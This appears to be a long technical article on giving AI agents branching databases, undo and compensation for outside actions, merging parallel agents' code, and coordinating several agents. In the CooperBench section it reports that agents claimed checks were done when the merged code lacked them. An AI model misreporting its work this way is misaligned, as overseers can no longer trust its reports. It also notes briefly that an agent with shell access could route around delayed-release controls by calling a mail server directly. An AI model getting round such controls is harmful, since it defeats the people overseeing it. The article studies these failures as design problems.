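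Dolt, a database modelled on git, stores tables as a tree of small chunks and identifies each chunk by a hash of its contents. A branch is a pointer to the root of the tree. Changing a row creates new versions of the chunk that holds it and every chunk above it, up to the root, and the branches still share the rest. Two subtrees with the same hash are identical, so Dolt can skip them when it compares branches. This makes it much easier to find and merge changes, but every read has to traverse the tree.

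### Storage for ten branches

Suppose a 100 GB database has ten branches, each of which changes 1% of the rows. Ten full copies would take 1,000 GB on top of the original. With copy-on-write, each branch needs about 1 GB if the changed rows sit next to each other, so all ten need about 10 GB.

Scattered changes take more room, because a block-level system copies a whole block even if only one row in it changes. If each block holds k rows and the changes fall at random, a branch copies this share of the blocks:

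1 − 0.99^k

Ang and colleagues say blocks are usually 4 to 64 KB. If a row takes 200 bytes, a 4 KB block holds about 20 rows and a 64 KB block about 320.

| Method | Extra storage per branch | Extra storage for ten branches |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 100 GB | 1,000 GB |
| Copy-on-write, changed rows together | 1 GB | 10 GB |
| Copy-on-write, scattered rows, 4 KB blocks | 18 GB | 182 GB |
| Copy-on-write, scattered rows, 64 KB blocks | 96 GB | 960 GB |

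In the last case, copy-on-write saves almost nothing. A log-based design can avoid much of this growth by storing a record of each change instead of a whole block. All the designs must keep old data that the original has replaced but a branch still uses, so a forgotten branch takes up more space over time. Neon therefore recommends giving branches an expiry date, which users can set up to 30 days ahead.

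### Why agents strain these systems

A developer may create one branch for a feature and keep it for a week, while an agent can create a branch before each risky step and go back whenever the step fails. In one of Ang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to sort customers into loyalty tiers. It creates branch B1 and adds a column for the tier, then creates B2 from B1 and fills in the column. Nearly every customer ends up in the lowest tier, so the agent returns to B1, creates B3 from there and tries different thresholds.

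*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches and performed 50 times as many rollbacks as people did. If both figures compare the same groups, agents rolled back about 2.5 times as often per branch. The paper gives no dates, sample or method for them, so they support the claim that agents use branches differently but shouldn't be used to forecast load. In the paper's tests on database questions, success rose by 14–70% as models made more attempts, which gives developers a reason to let agents explore.

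Existing databases can share data between branches, but Liu and colleagues argue that these databases are far from ready to handle thousands of nearly identical copies when all but one will be thrown away. Database designers have usually assumed that rollbacks are rare. Xata has already built a new storage system, which it says it needed to support very large numbers of databases and branches cheaply, including free ones that sit idle most of the time.

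### The BranchBench results

Ang and colleagues released BranchBench in April 2026 to measure this kind of use. Its test database describes a wholesale business with five warehouses. In each step, an agent creates a branch, changes it, runs queries to judge the result, and sometimes deletes the branch. The researchers gave each system two hours on each of five workloads. The table shows how many steps the two most capable systems, Neon and Dolt, completed.

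| Workload | What happens on the branches | Steps | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Agents alter tables, fill in data and run tests | 100 | 25 | All |
| Failure reproduction | An agent replays old transactions to find the one that caused an error | 10 | All | All |
| Data cleaning | Agents try different repairs and compare them | 200 | 26 | All |
| Tree search | Agents extend the most promising of many partial plans | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
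| Simulation | Each of 1,000 branches plays out one random future | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

Neon's hosted service allowed only 20 active branches because each had its own server, and requests failed once a workload needed more. Branching from a log doesn't itself impose this limit. Dolt had no such limit, but its reads slowed down as branches and changes accumulated, and the simulation became so slow that it didn't shut down cleanly at the deadline. Overall, Dolt's reads took 5 to 4,000 times as long as Neon's, while Neon took 25 times as long to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Part of Neon's delay came from the network, which Dolt avoided because the researchers ran it on their own machine.

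Tiger Data, another PostgreSQL host, completed only failure reproduction because undocumented request limits blocked the rest. Xata was slow to create branches and then disabled the researchers' access. PostgreSQL's built-in methods, fast file cloning and ordinary transactions, completed failure reproduction and the simulation, in which each branch could be discarded once the agent had judged it. They couldn't handle the other three because cloning requires everyone to disconnect from the original database, and rolling back a transaction destroys work the agent might want to compare.

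A follow-up by Ang, Huang and colleagues, *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), reports that no system completed the benchmark "even at a modest scale factor". It comes from the same group and appears to describe the same experiments, so it doesn't add independent evidence. Neon and Dolt did finish a reduced version with one warehouse and fewer agents and steps.

A newer system has done better, though in its developers' own tests. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added branches, comparisons and merges to MatrixOne, a database that most of them work on. Cloning a 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds and 314 KB, compared with 115 seconds and 34 GB for inserting the rows into a new table. The simulation with 1,000 agents finished in 400 seconds, while Dolt did not finish in two hours. MatrixOne was 8 to 19 times as fast as Dolt in the other four workloads. However, Gou and colleagues changed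 the settings of all four to five agents taking 20 steps each, which makes the tree search a tenth as long as the original. The speeds are promising but not directly comparable with the table above.

BranchBench also doesn't test how well a system merges an agent's changes back into a database that colleagues have kept using, which is the most important problem for shared state. All its branches belong to one task, and no other user touches the database.

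### Merging a branch back

The system can discard a branch by simply deleting it, but to merge one it has to work out how the branch and the original have each changed since they separated, and then decide which changes can be combined. Many branching products leave merging to the user. Xata's *PostgreSQL Branching* lists both Neon and Supabase as needing outside tools to merge a branch into production.

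Gou and colleagues use a three-way merge, which compares the original and the branch with the snapshot they started from. Simply replacing the original with the branch would cause a lost update across the whole database. The merge keeps a change to a row if only one side has made one. If both have changed the row differently, the result depends on the policy the user chose: FAIL stops the merge, SKIP keeps the original's row and ACCEPT keeps the branch's.

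Automatically generated identifiers can cause serious merge errors. Suppose the last order in the shop is number 1000 when the agent creates its branch. The agent adds a test order with three items, and the branch numbers it 1001. A customer then orders two items from the live shop, which also assigns number 1001. The merge treats these unrelated orders as two versions of the same row. Under ACCEPT, the test order replaces the customer's. Under SKIP, if the database identifies each item by its order number and position, the merge keeps the customer's two items but adds the agent's third to the customer's order, because no live row conflicts with it. A correct merge would have to give the test order a new number and update every row that refers to it.

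Write skew can break rules that involve several rows or tables. Suppose a shop has ten lamps in its stock table and must never reserve more than that. The agent reserves six on its branch while a coworker reserves six on the original. Each reservation is a separate row, so a row-by-row merge accepts both, and the shop has promised twelve lamps. Gou and colleagues describe this problem as harder than choosing between two versions of a row and leave it for future work. Their merge also requires the two versions to have compatible table structures, which is a serious limitation for coding agents that add and remove columns.

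It is often better to merge the script that changes a database than the changed data. An agent can develop this script, called a migration, on a database branch, then commit it to git and discard the branch. Someone reviews the script and runs it on the live database, where it works on the current rows and the database assigns new identifiers. The script should recheck its assumptions when it runs, because the live data may contain cases that didn't exist when the agent tested it.

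The state of the program that uses the database also needs to match the branch. *Agentic Data Environments* gives the example of an agent exploring table designs in a running Python session. If only the database goes back to an earlier state, the session still has the newer design in memory. Returning a whole session to an earlier point therefore requires restoring the state of running programs as well as the worktree and the database.

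### What no snapshot can recall

A branch of the shop's database contains customers' real email addresses, but the mail server isn't part of the branch. If the shop's code emails a new invoice whenever an order changes, an agent testing its tax fix on the branch will send invoices to real people. Discarding the branch removes the shop's record of sending those emails but doesn't recall them.

Restoring an old state can make the damage worse. Suppose a task charges a customer's card and then fails, and the harness restores the database to its snapshot from before the task. The bank still has the charge, but the shop's records don't show it, so the next attempt charges the customer again. An agent that gets an error from a remote service may also not know whether its action took effect, because the connection can fail after the service has acted (*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with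 Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, 2026). Some services accept an *idempotency key*, a unique label for each request, and ignore a second request with the same label. The agent's developers can't add this protection if the service doesn't support it.

A full simulation of the environment would need outside services that can also return to earlier states. In their follow-up paper, Ang and colleagues propose that such services offer versioned interfaces or that the environment replay recorded answers. Replay suits a training container, but on a live system somebody has to decide which actions may reach outside services and when.

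### Dry runs and delayed release

A *dry run* reports what an action would do without doing it. `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. In a database, an agent can start a transaction, run an update, count the affected rows and roll back. In the alleged 48,218-file deletion, a dry run could have exposed the problem with the script, because it would have listed more than seven times as many files as the mirror contained. But the state can change between the dry run and the real run (a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap). An agent can rehearse an action on an outside service only if the service provides a way to do so, such as a payment company's test mode.

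With *delayed release*, the system holds an outgoing action until the rest of the task has succeeded. A common version is the transactional outbox. The shop writes the order change and the email into its database in one transaction, and a separate program sends the email afterwards. If the transaction fails, the program has no email to send. If the program crashes after sending an email but before recording that it did so, it sends the email again. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) notes that outboxes and receivers that ignore duplicates don't guarantee that every kind of outside action happens exactly once.

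*Cordon* (2026) applies delayed release to agents' tool calls. It groups calls into a transaction and holds the external ones until the whole group passes a check against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. Because the check happens at release, it can catch a permission withdrawn while the agent was working. Cordon guarantees a true rollback only for local state that it can recover.

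An agent can't always postpone an action. It can continue working without knowing whether an email has arrived, but it can't plan a trip around a flight until the airline confirms the seat. It has to take actions like booking the seat before it can continue, and the system needs a way to compensate for them if a later step fails.

### Compensating actions

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed such a method for databases in 1987, under the name *sagas*. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes it, a saga splits one long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensating action that can undo its effects. If steps T₁, T₂ and T₃ succeed and T₄ fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

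T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

For a travel booking, the compensations might cancel the car, the hotel and the flight. Each small transaction finishes quickly, so nothing stays locked while the trip is being planned. However, other people can see and act on the intermediate states.

A compensation should reverse the agent's change rather than restore the old value, because others may have changed the value since. Suppose the agent takes three lamps out of a stock of ten, and a customer then buys two, which leaves five. If the agent's task fails and its compensation sets the stock back to ten, the count no longer includes the customer's purchase. Adding three gives the correct figure, eight. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that when several agents' actions overlap, undoing one agent's work may also need coordination with the others.

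Compensation can also fail or only partly succeed. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and sending an apology doesn't retract the original email. The same architecture paper classifies actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for non-compensable actions.

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. It records each step's inputs, outputs and context, and orders the compensations using a graph of the dependencies between steps. RAC criticises SagaLLM's reliance on prompts, because a model that makes mistakes while doing the work may also make them while undoing it. Software that selects a compensation from a recorded list avoids that risk, but somebody still has to write a correct compensation for every tool.

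### Results from Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines delayed release with compensation. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that specifies what the tool affects and whether its effects can be undone. Reversible actions such as hotel bookings run immediately, and the system compensates for them if the task fails. The system queues irreversible actions such as emails, and the agent receives only a notice that the message is in the queue. Before releasing anything, Atomix checks that no earlier unfinished work on the same resource could still change the outcome.

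Atomix was tested on this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, because the task failed, timed out, lost to an alternative plan, relied on stale data or didn't pass a final check. Atomix sent none of them. A saga sent 400, because in four of the five situations it had already released the email before the failure. A system that restored a checkpoint and tried again sent 200. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix wasn't simply blocking everything. Two other methods also sent none of the unwanted emails, but they needed more custom code for the email tool.

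The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, on 30 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. The researchers made each tool call fail with a probability of 30%, much more often than calls to a real service would. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks cleanly, only one task more than restoring a checkpoint and retrying, which completed 53%. Six other methods, including sagas, completed 0–7%. The researchers built all the competing methods themselves, so each result depends on how well they did so.

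The protection depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the irreversible emails, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted ones. Tool developers don't yet have a standard way to supply the necessary information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists eight ways outside effects can go wrong and finds that the annotations in MCP, a common protocol for connecting tools to models, express none of the required guarantees in full. Research has also concentrated on other problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

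Atomix also controls only calls that pass through its adapters. An agent with a shell and network access could contact the mail server directly with `curl`, a command-line program for sending requests, and the message would go out immediately. Delayed release therefore requires a sandbox that blocks every other route out.

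## Merging changes made in parallel

Agents that work in separate worktrees produce separate branches, which someone eventually has to combine. Git does this with a *three-way merge*, the method MatrixOne applies to database rows, but git compares lines of text. It first finds the common ancestor, the latest commit that both branches contain, and then compares each branch's version of a file with the ancestor's. Suppose agent A fixes the tax bug, agent B adds gift cards, and both edit `checkout.py`. The table shows three lines from different parts of the file.

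| Common ancestor | Agent A's branch | Agent B's branch | Merged file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shipping = 500` | `shipping = 500` | `shipping = 700` | `shipping = 700` |
| `currency = "usd"` | `currency = "USD"` | `currency = "USD"` | `currency = "USD"` |
| `taxable = price` | `taxable = price - discount` | `taxable = price - card` | Conflict |

Without the ancestor, git couldn't determine whether agent B had raised the shipping fee or agent A had lowered it. In the last row both agents changed the same line in different ways, so git reports a *textual conflict*. Git writes both versions of the line into the file between marker lines and keeps all three original versions of the file in the staging area, where a person or an agent can inspect them. The correct line might subtract both amounts, or only the discount if gift cards don't reduce the taxable amount, and git can't determine which from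 the text alone.

Git also reports a conflict when one branch edits a file that the other deletes, or when both create a file with the same name and different contents. Some reported conflicts are false alarms. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (Shen, 2026) uses a benchmark of 180 conflicts, 44 of which human reviewers judged to be false because the edits overlapped as text but were logically compatible.

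### A clean merge that breaks the program

In a *semantic conflict*, two changes merge cleanly as text but break the program together. Suppose agent A renames an argument of the tax function from `discount` to `reduction` and updates every existing call. Meanwhile, agent B adds a new call in another file:

```python
# tax.py on agent A's branch
def tax(price, reduction):
    return (price - reduction) * TAX_RATE

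# gift_cards.py on agent B's branch
def tax_with_card(price, card):
    return tax(price, discount=card.value)
```

Each branch passes its own tests, because agent B's branch still has the old `tax` function. The branches edit different files, so Git merges them without a conflict. The first gift card payment then raises `TypeError: tax() got an unexpected keyword argument 'discount'`.

Errors like this are easy to spot once the code runs, and in some languages the compiler would reject the call. The conflict between the cached prices and the bulk update described earlier is worse, because the shop runs normally after the merge but shows customers old prices.

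### What "Passes Alone, Fails Together" found

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to measure these failures. For each pair of tasks, an agent solves both separately from the same commit, without seeing the other solution. The researchers then merge the two patches. They run the hidden tests for both tasks on each patch alone and on the merged code. If F_A and F_B are the sets of tests that fail with each patch alone, and F_AB is the set that fails after the merge, the measure of interference is

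Δ = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

which is the number of tests that fail only when the patches are combined.

At first the researchers tested each patch only on its own task, but tested the merged code on both tasks. If patch B alone broke one of task A's tests, the failure first showed up after the merge and looked like interference. Agents' edits to test files also distorted the results. Nearly all the apparent interference disappeared once the researchers discarded those edits and ran both tasks' tests on each patch as well as on the merged code.

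The researchers drew their real tasks from 685 merged pull requests to Django, a Python framework for building websites. These included 4,262 pairs that changed at least one source file in common. They kept a pair only if the two human patches applied to a shared commit and merged without a textual conflict, and if each task's tests failed before its fix and passed after it. That left 417 pairs. An agent attempted each pair in two harnesses, and only one of the 834 runs showed interference.

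This is weak evidence that semantic conflicts are rare. Maintainers had already accepted both changes in every pair, so review had probably removed most incompatibilities. Xia and colleagues also count interference only when each patch solves its own task, and they don't report how many of the 834 runs met that condition.

They therefore built harder cases from 12 real Django helper functions. A script renamed the helper, added a required argument or changed what it returned, while GPT-5.5 wrote new code that used it. In one case, the script renamed `phone2numeric`, which converts letters in a phone number to digits, while the agent wrote a function that stripped out spaces and hyphens and then called `phone2numeric`. In 105 of 108 runs (97%), the two changes passed separately and merged cleanly but failed together. These tasks were designed to make the changes collide, so the rate in ordinary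 parallel work could be almost anywhere between this result and the earlier one.

Agents failed much less often when they knew about the other change. In a simpler set of tasks, agents wrote wrappers around four invented helpers, some of which a script changed. Agents that couldn't see a rename or a new required argument failed on every affected helper. Agents that saw the finished edit first had no failures on these changes, and averaged 0.13 failures per run when the return type changed. A message of about 130 tokens describing the edit worked nearly as well, cutting the average number of failures from 2.50 to 0.04.

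A similar message prevented failure in 89 of the 108 runs on the Django helpers (82%). The rate was 93% among patches that merged cleanly, which implies that 12 of the 19 failures were textual conflicts. Some agents, told that a helper would need a new argument, edited the helper themselves and conflicted with the script's edit. The messages were complete and accurate because the researchers generated them from a finished change. An agent that is still working can offer only a plan or a half-written patch, and Xia and colleagues didn't test those.

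### Conflict rates in public repositories

Textual conflicts are much easier to count, because git can replay a merge without running the program. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) collected 142,652 pull requests by five coding agents and tried to merge each into the branch it proposed to change. They could replay 107,026 of these merges, and 27.7% of those produced a textual conflict. The conflict rate rose from about 10% for requests that changed around two lines to nearly 30% at 25 lines, then levelled off at about a third.

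The dataset includes only requests that were still open or had been closed without merging. Ogenrwot and Businge reasonably excluded merged requests because git doesn't preserve conflict markers once a developer has resolved them. But a conflict may be the reason a request wasn't merged, so this selection could inflate the conflict rate. For open requests, the replay also used the current base branch, so a request abandoned months ago had to merge with everything added since. Requests with a recorded conflict make up about 3% of the 932,791 in the original collection. The share that conflicted at any point must be higher, because some merged requests had conflicts that were fixed before merging, but it could be well below 27.7%.

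*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, July 2026) examines how often two agents' requests conflict with each other. It uses 33,596 requests from a curated part of the same collection, dating from December 2024 to July 2025. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's request in the same repository. The researchers sampled one such pair per repository and merged the two branches. The branches conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product (119 of 601) and 41.7% of pairs from different products, such as Codex and Cursor (48 of 115).

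In about 42% of the conflicts, one agent edited a file that the other had deleted, or both created the same file. Source code made up 84% of the affected files, contrary to the common assumption that agents' changes conflict mainly in dependency lists.

The gap between agent products is less certain than it looks. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) compared same-product and different-product pairs within the 60 repositories that had both. The conflict rates were 28.3% for the same product and 43.3% for different products, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that lopsided about 8% of the time. They no longer claim that mixing products causes conflicts.

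Both studies use git's definition of a conflict, so neither counts semantic conflicts. Their rates differ partly because one merges a request into its base branch and the other merges two requests with each other. They also weight their data differently. Ogenrwot and Businge count every request equally, and 69% of theirs came from Codex, which had the highest conflict rate (32%). The other four agents' requests conflicted 18% of the time. Xu and colleagues count each repository once, because ten busy repositories supplied 91% of all pairs. Their figure therefore describes a pair from a typical repository, and pairs from very busy repositories may be very different. Subramanian and colleagues examined a larger set of 577,045 pairs and found that only 7.4% had changed any of the same files.

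Merging two branches can also make the wrong request seem responsible for a conflict. Suppose agent A starts from the main branch on Monday and edits `checkout.py`. On Tuesday, a colleague merges a change to the same lines into the main branch. On Wednesday, agent B starts from the updated main branch and edits only `gift_cards.py`. If somebody then merges the two agents' branches, their common ancestor is Monday's commit, so git treats the colleague's change as part of agent B's branch. It reports a conflict in `checkout.py`, even though the two agents never edited the same file.

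Subramanian and colleagues found that 79 of the 167 conflicts in their sample were between pairs of requests that edited no files in common. They could rebuild 48 of those pairs by applying each agent's own changes to a shared starting point, and all 48 then merged cleanly. A good part of the measured conflict between agents therefore comes from branches that started at different times. These conflicts are still a real problem, but bringing old branches up to date would remove many of them.

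### Which pairs to test first

With n open changes, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

because each change can pair with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Thirty open changes make 435 pairs. A textual merge took a median of 0.02 seconds in Subramanian and colleagues' logs, so checking all 435 for textual conflicts would take about nine seconds. If the project's tests take ten minutes, testing every pair would use 72.5 hours of machine time. Even that would miss a failure that needs three changes together, and there are 4,060 possible groups of three.

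Subramanian and colleagues also tried to predict from a repository's history which pairs of requests would conflict. Checking only whether two requests edited the same file misses the 79 conflicts described above. A better rule checks whether any file changed on both branches since their common ancestor, including through changes that came from the main branch. Given a random conflicting pair and a random clean pair, this rule ranked the conflicting pair higher 88% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 69% for checking edited files alone.

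The researchers also trained two statistical models on 12 such features and tested them on 497 pairs from repositories not used in training. The third of pairs ranked highest contained 81% of the conflicts for one model and 83% for the other, compared with 33% for a random order. With 30 open changes, that means testing 145 of the 435 pairs first.

These models predict textual conflicts, though, which are so quick to check that Subramanian and colleagues recommend checking every pair. Ranking the pairs would save time when tests are slow, but they didn't evaluate that use. The models might also rank the wrong pairs first. In the renamed-argument example, the agents edited different files, and if they started from the same commit, their histories share no file either. For semantic conflicts, it would probably be better to start with pairs in which one change alters a function that the other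 calls.

### Updating branches and merge queues

A team can avoid testing changes in pairs by testing each change against the code it will join. One way is to *rebase* a branch, replaying its commits on top of the latest main branch, and then run the tests. If agent A's rename is already in the main branch, agent B's gift-card tests fail after the rebase, before the broken call reaches anyone else.

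The weakness is that every merge makes all the other branches out of date. GitHub, which hosts most public git repositories, describes developers having to repeat the process each time someone else's request merged first. If 30 requests merge one at a time and the rest update and rerun their tests after each merge, the project runs its tests 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 times. Updating only the next request in line cuts this to 30 runs, but they must run one after another, which takes five hours if each takes ten minutes.

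A *merge queue* automates this and overlaps the test runs. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* explains that when the first request joins the queue, the system creates a temporary branch containing the main branch plus that request. When the second joins, the system creates another branch containing the main branch plus both requests, and starts testing it without waiting for the first test to finish. If both pass, the system merges both requests into the main branch. If the first fails, the system removes that request, rebuilds the second branch without it and tests again. With enough machines and no failures, 30 requests need 30 runs and could finish in about ten minutes.

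When a request fails, the system has to rebuild everything behind it. If the first of 30 fails, 29 test runs start again. Moving an urgent request to the front also restarts every run in progress. A test that fails at random causes the same restarts as a real fault, so GitHub lets teams accept a group if its last temporary branch passes, even if an earlier one failed.

A queue also can't find conflicts that the tests don't cover. When it does find a conflict, it rejects whichever change arrived second, whether that is agent A's rename or the gift cards, even if that change matters more to the shop. Changes that work only together can't get in as separate requests. Suppose one request changes the format in which the shop saves invoices and another changes the code that reads them. GitHub requires each request to pass its own checks before it joins the queue, and each would fail alone. Putting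 both changes into one request solves the problem, but somebody has to notice that they belong together.

*BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could manage a queue of pull requests more intelligently. Its 581 pull requests were written for 18 real repositories and deliberately included conflicts, dependencies, duplicates and groups that must merge together or not at all. An agent saw up to 32 new requests at a time and chose which to merge and in what order. Some combinations passed the public tests but failed hidden ones.

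For each group of related requests, the score is the size of the set the agent merged as a share of the largest safe set, or zero if the merged set was unsafe. The best model averaged 66.6%, compared with 53.1% for the strongest method that considered requests one at a time, but only 8 of 324 runs handled a whole queue perfectly. The models' main difficulty seems to have been noticing how requests were related. They identified only 35–58% of the important relations, and they performed better when the researchers supplied those relations. The requests were designed to interact, so the gain from considering them together would probably be smaller in an ordinary queue.

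### Models that resolve conflicts

When git does report a conflict, a language model can propose a resolution. *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) collects 7,938 conflicts from 1,439 repositories and compares models' resolutions with the ones developers committed. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the developer in 52.6% of cases across all languages, ignoring comments and formatting. It wrote different code in 42.1% and left the conflict in place in the rest. Different code isn't always wrong, but a wrong resolution is worse than an unresolved conflict because it removes the markers that would alert a developer to the problem.

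Schesch and Ernst calculate that if a wrong resolution does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, every model is harmful overall. Their figures across languages support this, although in the Java results Grok 4 comes out slightly ahead because it left 42% of conflicts unresolved.

Shen tested newer models on 49 true conflicts and required an answer to each. GPT-5.4 matched the developer's solution in 55% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 62%. The best traditional merge tool matched it in 37%, largely because it gave no answer for ten of them. Another model judged the matches. In a check against human labels, it accepted no bad resolutions but rejected 35% of the good ones. If it rejected good resolutions from GPT-5.4 at the same rate, the true figure would be around 85%. But it also accepted four of the five resolutions that failed a basic check of the code's structure, so its approval isn't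 fully reliable either. For comparison, in Subramanian and colleagues' data, keeping the later request's version reproduced the final code exactly in about half of the conflicting passages.

Training can make models more willing to guess. Schesch and Ernst used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model on Java conflicts. The reward was 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for the same code with different formatting or comments, 0.1 for leaving the conflict in place, and 0 for anything else. Under this rule, guessing earns more on average than leaving the conflict in place whenever the chance of an exact match is above 10%. If, in practice, a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than two-thirds sure.

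| Result on Java conflicts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the developer's code | 13.4% | 58.9% |
| Wrote different code | 15.4% | 35.5% |
| Left the conflict in place | 70.7% | 5.6% |

The model became much more capable but also produced more than twice as many possibly wrong merges. Schesch and Ernst point out that a higher reward for leaving a conflict in place would make the model more cautious. Neither study addresses semantic conflicts, and a resolver that runs only when git reports a conflict would never process agent B's call to `tax` with the old argument name.

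## Coordinating several agents in one codebase

Agents that coordinate while they work can avoid conflicts that a merge tool would report later or miss. In the shop, before agent B writes a call to the tax function, it would need to learn that agent A is renaming the function's argument. Developers have tried letting agents claim tasks, letting them message each other, warning them when their edits overlap, and having a planner divide the work before anyone starts.

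### Task claims

Agents that choose their own work may choose the same task. If n agents each pick at random from k open tasks, the average number of different tasks they pick is

k(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ)

If 16 agents each pick one of 100 tasks at random, they cover about 15 tasks, so little work is duplicated. With only ten tasks, they cover about eight, and half the agents are redundant. Real agents may do worse, because several can settle on the same obvious next step.

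*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) tests two remedies with grite, Sarkar's own open-source tool, which keeps task records inside a git repository. With locks only, an agent takes a temporary lock on a task, and no other agent can start it until the first agent releases the lock or it expires. With locks and shared state, agents also check a record of finished tasks. The table gives the results for 32 agents.

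| | No coordination | Locks only | Locks and shared state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed work that repeated a finished task | 78% | 64% | 0% |
| Conflicting edits to task records | 410 | 138 | 48 |
| Different tasks finished per round | 2.33 | 3.84 | 8.00 |

A lock shows only that an agent is working on a task now. Once that agent finishes and releases the lock, the task looks free, and another agent may do it again. This weakness doesn't depend on what kind of agent holds the lock. Sarkar's agents were scripts working on abstract tasks, though, so the percentages don't predict what language models would do in a real repository.

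Duplicated work of this kind often doesn't appear in a project's public history. An agent that abandons a task because someone else finished it never opens a pull request, so conflict rates based on pull requests don't include that work.

The task records are also shared state. If a tracker saves whole files, updates can be lost when two agents edit the same record. Grite avoids this by storing each change as a separate event and combining the events.

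### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a large project that relied on very simple locks. Sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, each in its own container with its own clone of the repository. To claim a task, an agent added a text file such as `parse_if_statement.txt` to a shared folder called `current_tasks`. If two agents claimed the same task, git's synchronization forced the second to choose another. An agent that finished a task merged the others' changes, pushed its own and removed the file. The agents had no other way to communicate, and no agent directed the rest.

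This is close to the locks-only arrangement that did badly in Sarkar's simulation. The compiler's test suite probably made up for the missing record of finished tasks, because agents had no reason to work on a test that already passed.

The scheme broke down when the agents began compiling the Linux kernel. The kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test script that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the bug was in one or more of those files. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files, although some pairs of files failed only in combination and needed a further search.

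The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. It can build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, but it still has gaps, the programs it compiles run slowly, and new features often broke old ones. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, whose work includes the LLVM compiler and the Swift language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

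The run shows that agents can build something large with very little coordination, at least when good tests divide the work. Carlini didn't compare the run with one agent working on the same budget, so we don't know how much working in parallel helped. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found that Claude could usually resolve them.

### Messages between agents in CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether agents can coordinate by talking. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add one feature each to the same starting code. In one example, an agent changes how a program saves images so that they stay editable, while its partner adds backups to the same saving process.

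The researchers confirmed that the features in each group are compatible by writing a joint solution that passes every test. The separate reference solutions still conflict in 77.3% of tasks. Each agent works in its own container and can't see its partner's files, but it can send a message at any time, which appears in the partner's next prompt. The researchers then merge the two patches, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and run both features' tests. For comparison, they also have a single agent implement both features.

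Across five models, pairs of agents succeeded 30% less often on average than a single agent. The gap was larger for the strongest models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks when working in pairs, about half their success rate when working alone.

In a small experiment with 46 tasks, two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, three 46.5% and four 30.0%. Part of this decline would happen even if the agents didn't interfere with each other. If two agents fail independently, each succeeds with probability √0.686, or 83%, so three would all succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that agents interfered with each other more as the group grew.

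The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted the causes into three groups:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations about the partner | 42% | One agent states where it will insert its code, and the other proceeds as if that code won't exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises a check at certain lines and reports it done, but the merged code doesn't contain it |
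| Poor communication | 26% | One agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

Letting agents message each other made no significant difference to success, even though they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messages did reduce merge conflicts. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others, and pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned specific lines and files more often. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't settle how the code should behave. In one case, two agents divided the lines without trouble but still failed because they never discussed the values their code should use.

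Separate containers also left agents with no way to check a partner's claims. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training adds to the problem by teaching models to distrust statements they can't verify. They recommend that agents exchange things a partner can use directly, such as the exact first line of a function.

### Newer models and shared code

Newer models have narrowed the gap mainly when they could share code. A report on the project's website (CooperBench, 2026) gives results from May for GPT-5.5 on nearly the whole benchmark. *docs* (ProKil, 2026), a set of results in the project's GitHub repository, covers the same model on 50 tasks. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks.

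| Model and number of tasks | How the two agents worked | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 652 | Messages | About 50% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 | The benchmark's standard pair | 55% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, 50 | Messages | 48% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5, 50 | Shared git | 48% | 56% |
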